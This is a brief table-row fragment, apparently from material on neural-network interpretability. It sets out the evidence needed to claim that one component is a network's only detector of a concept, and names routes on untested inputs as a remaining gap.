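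| The component is the network's only detector of the concept | All the evidence for use, plus a search that finds no other route, including combinations of components | Routes that appear only on inputs nobody has tested |
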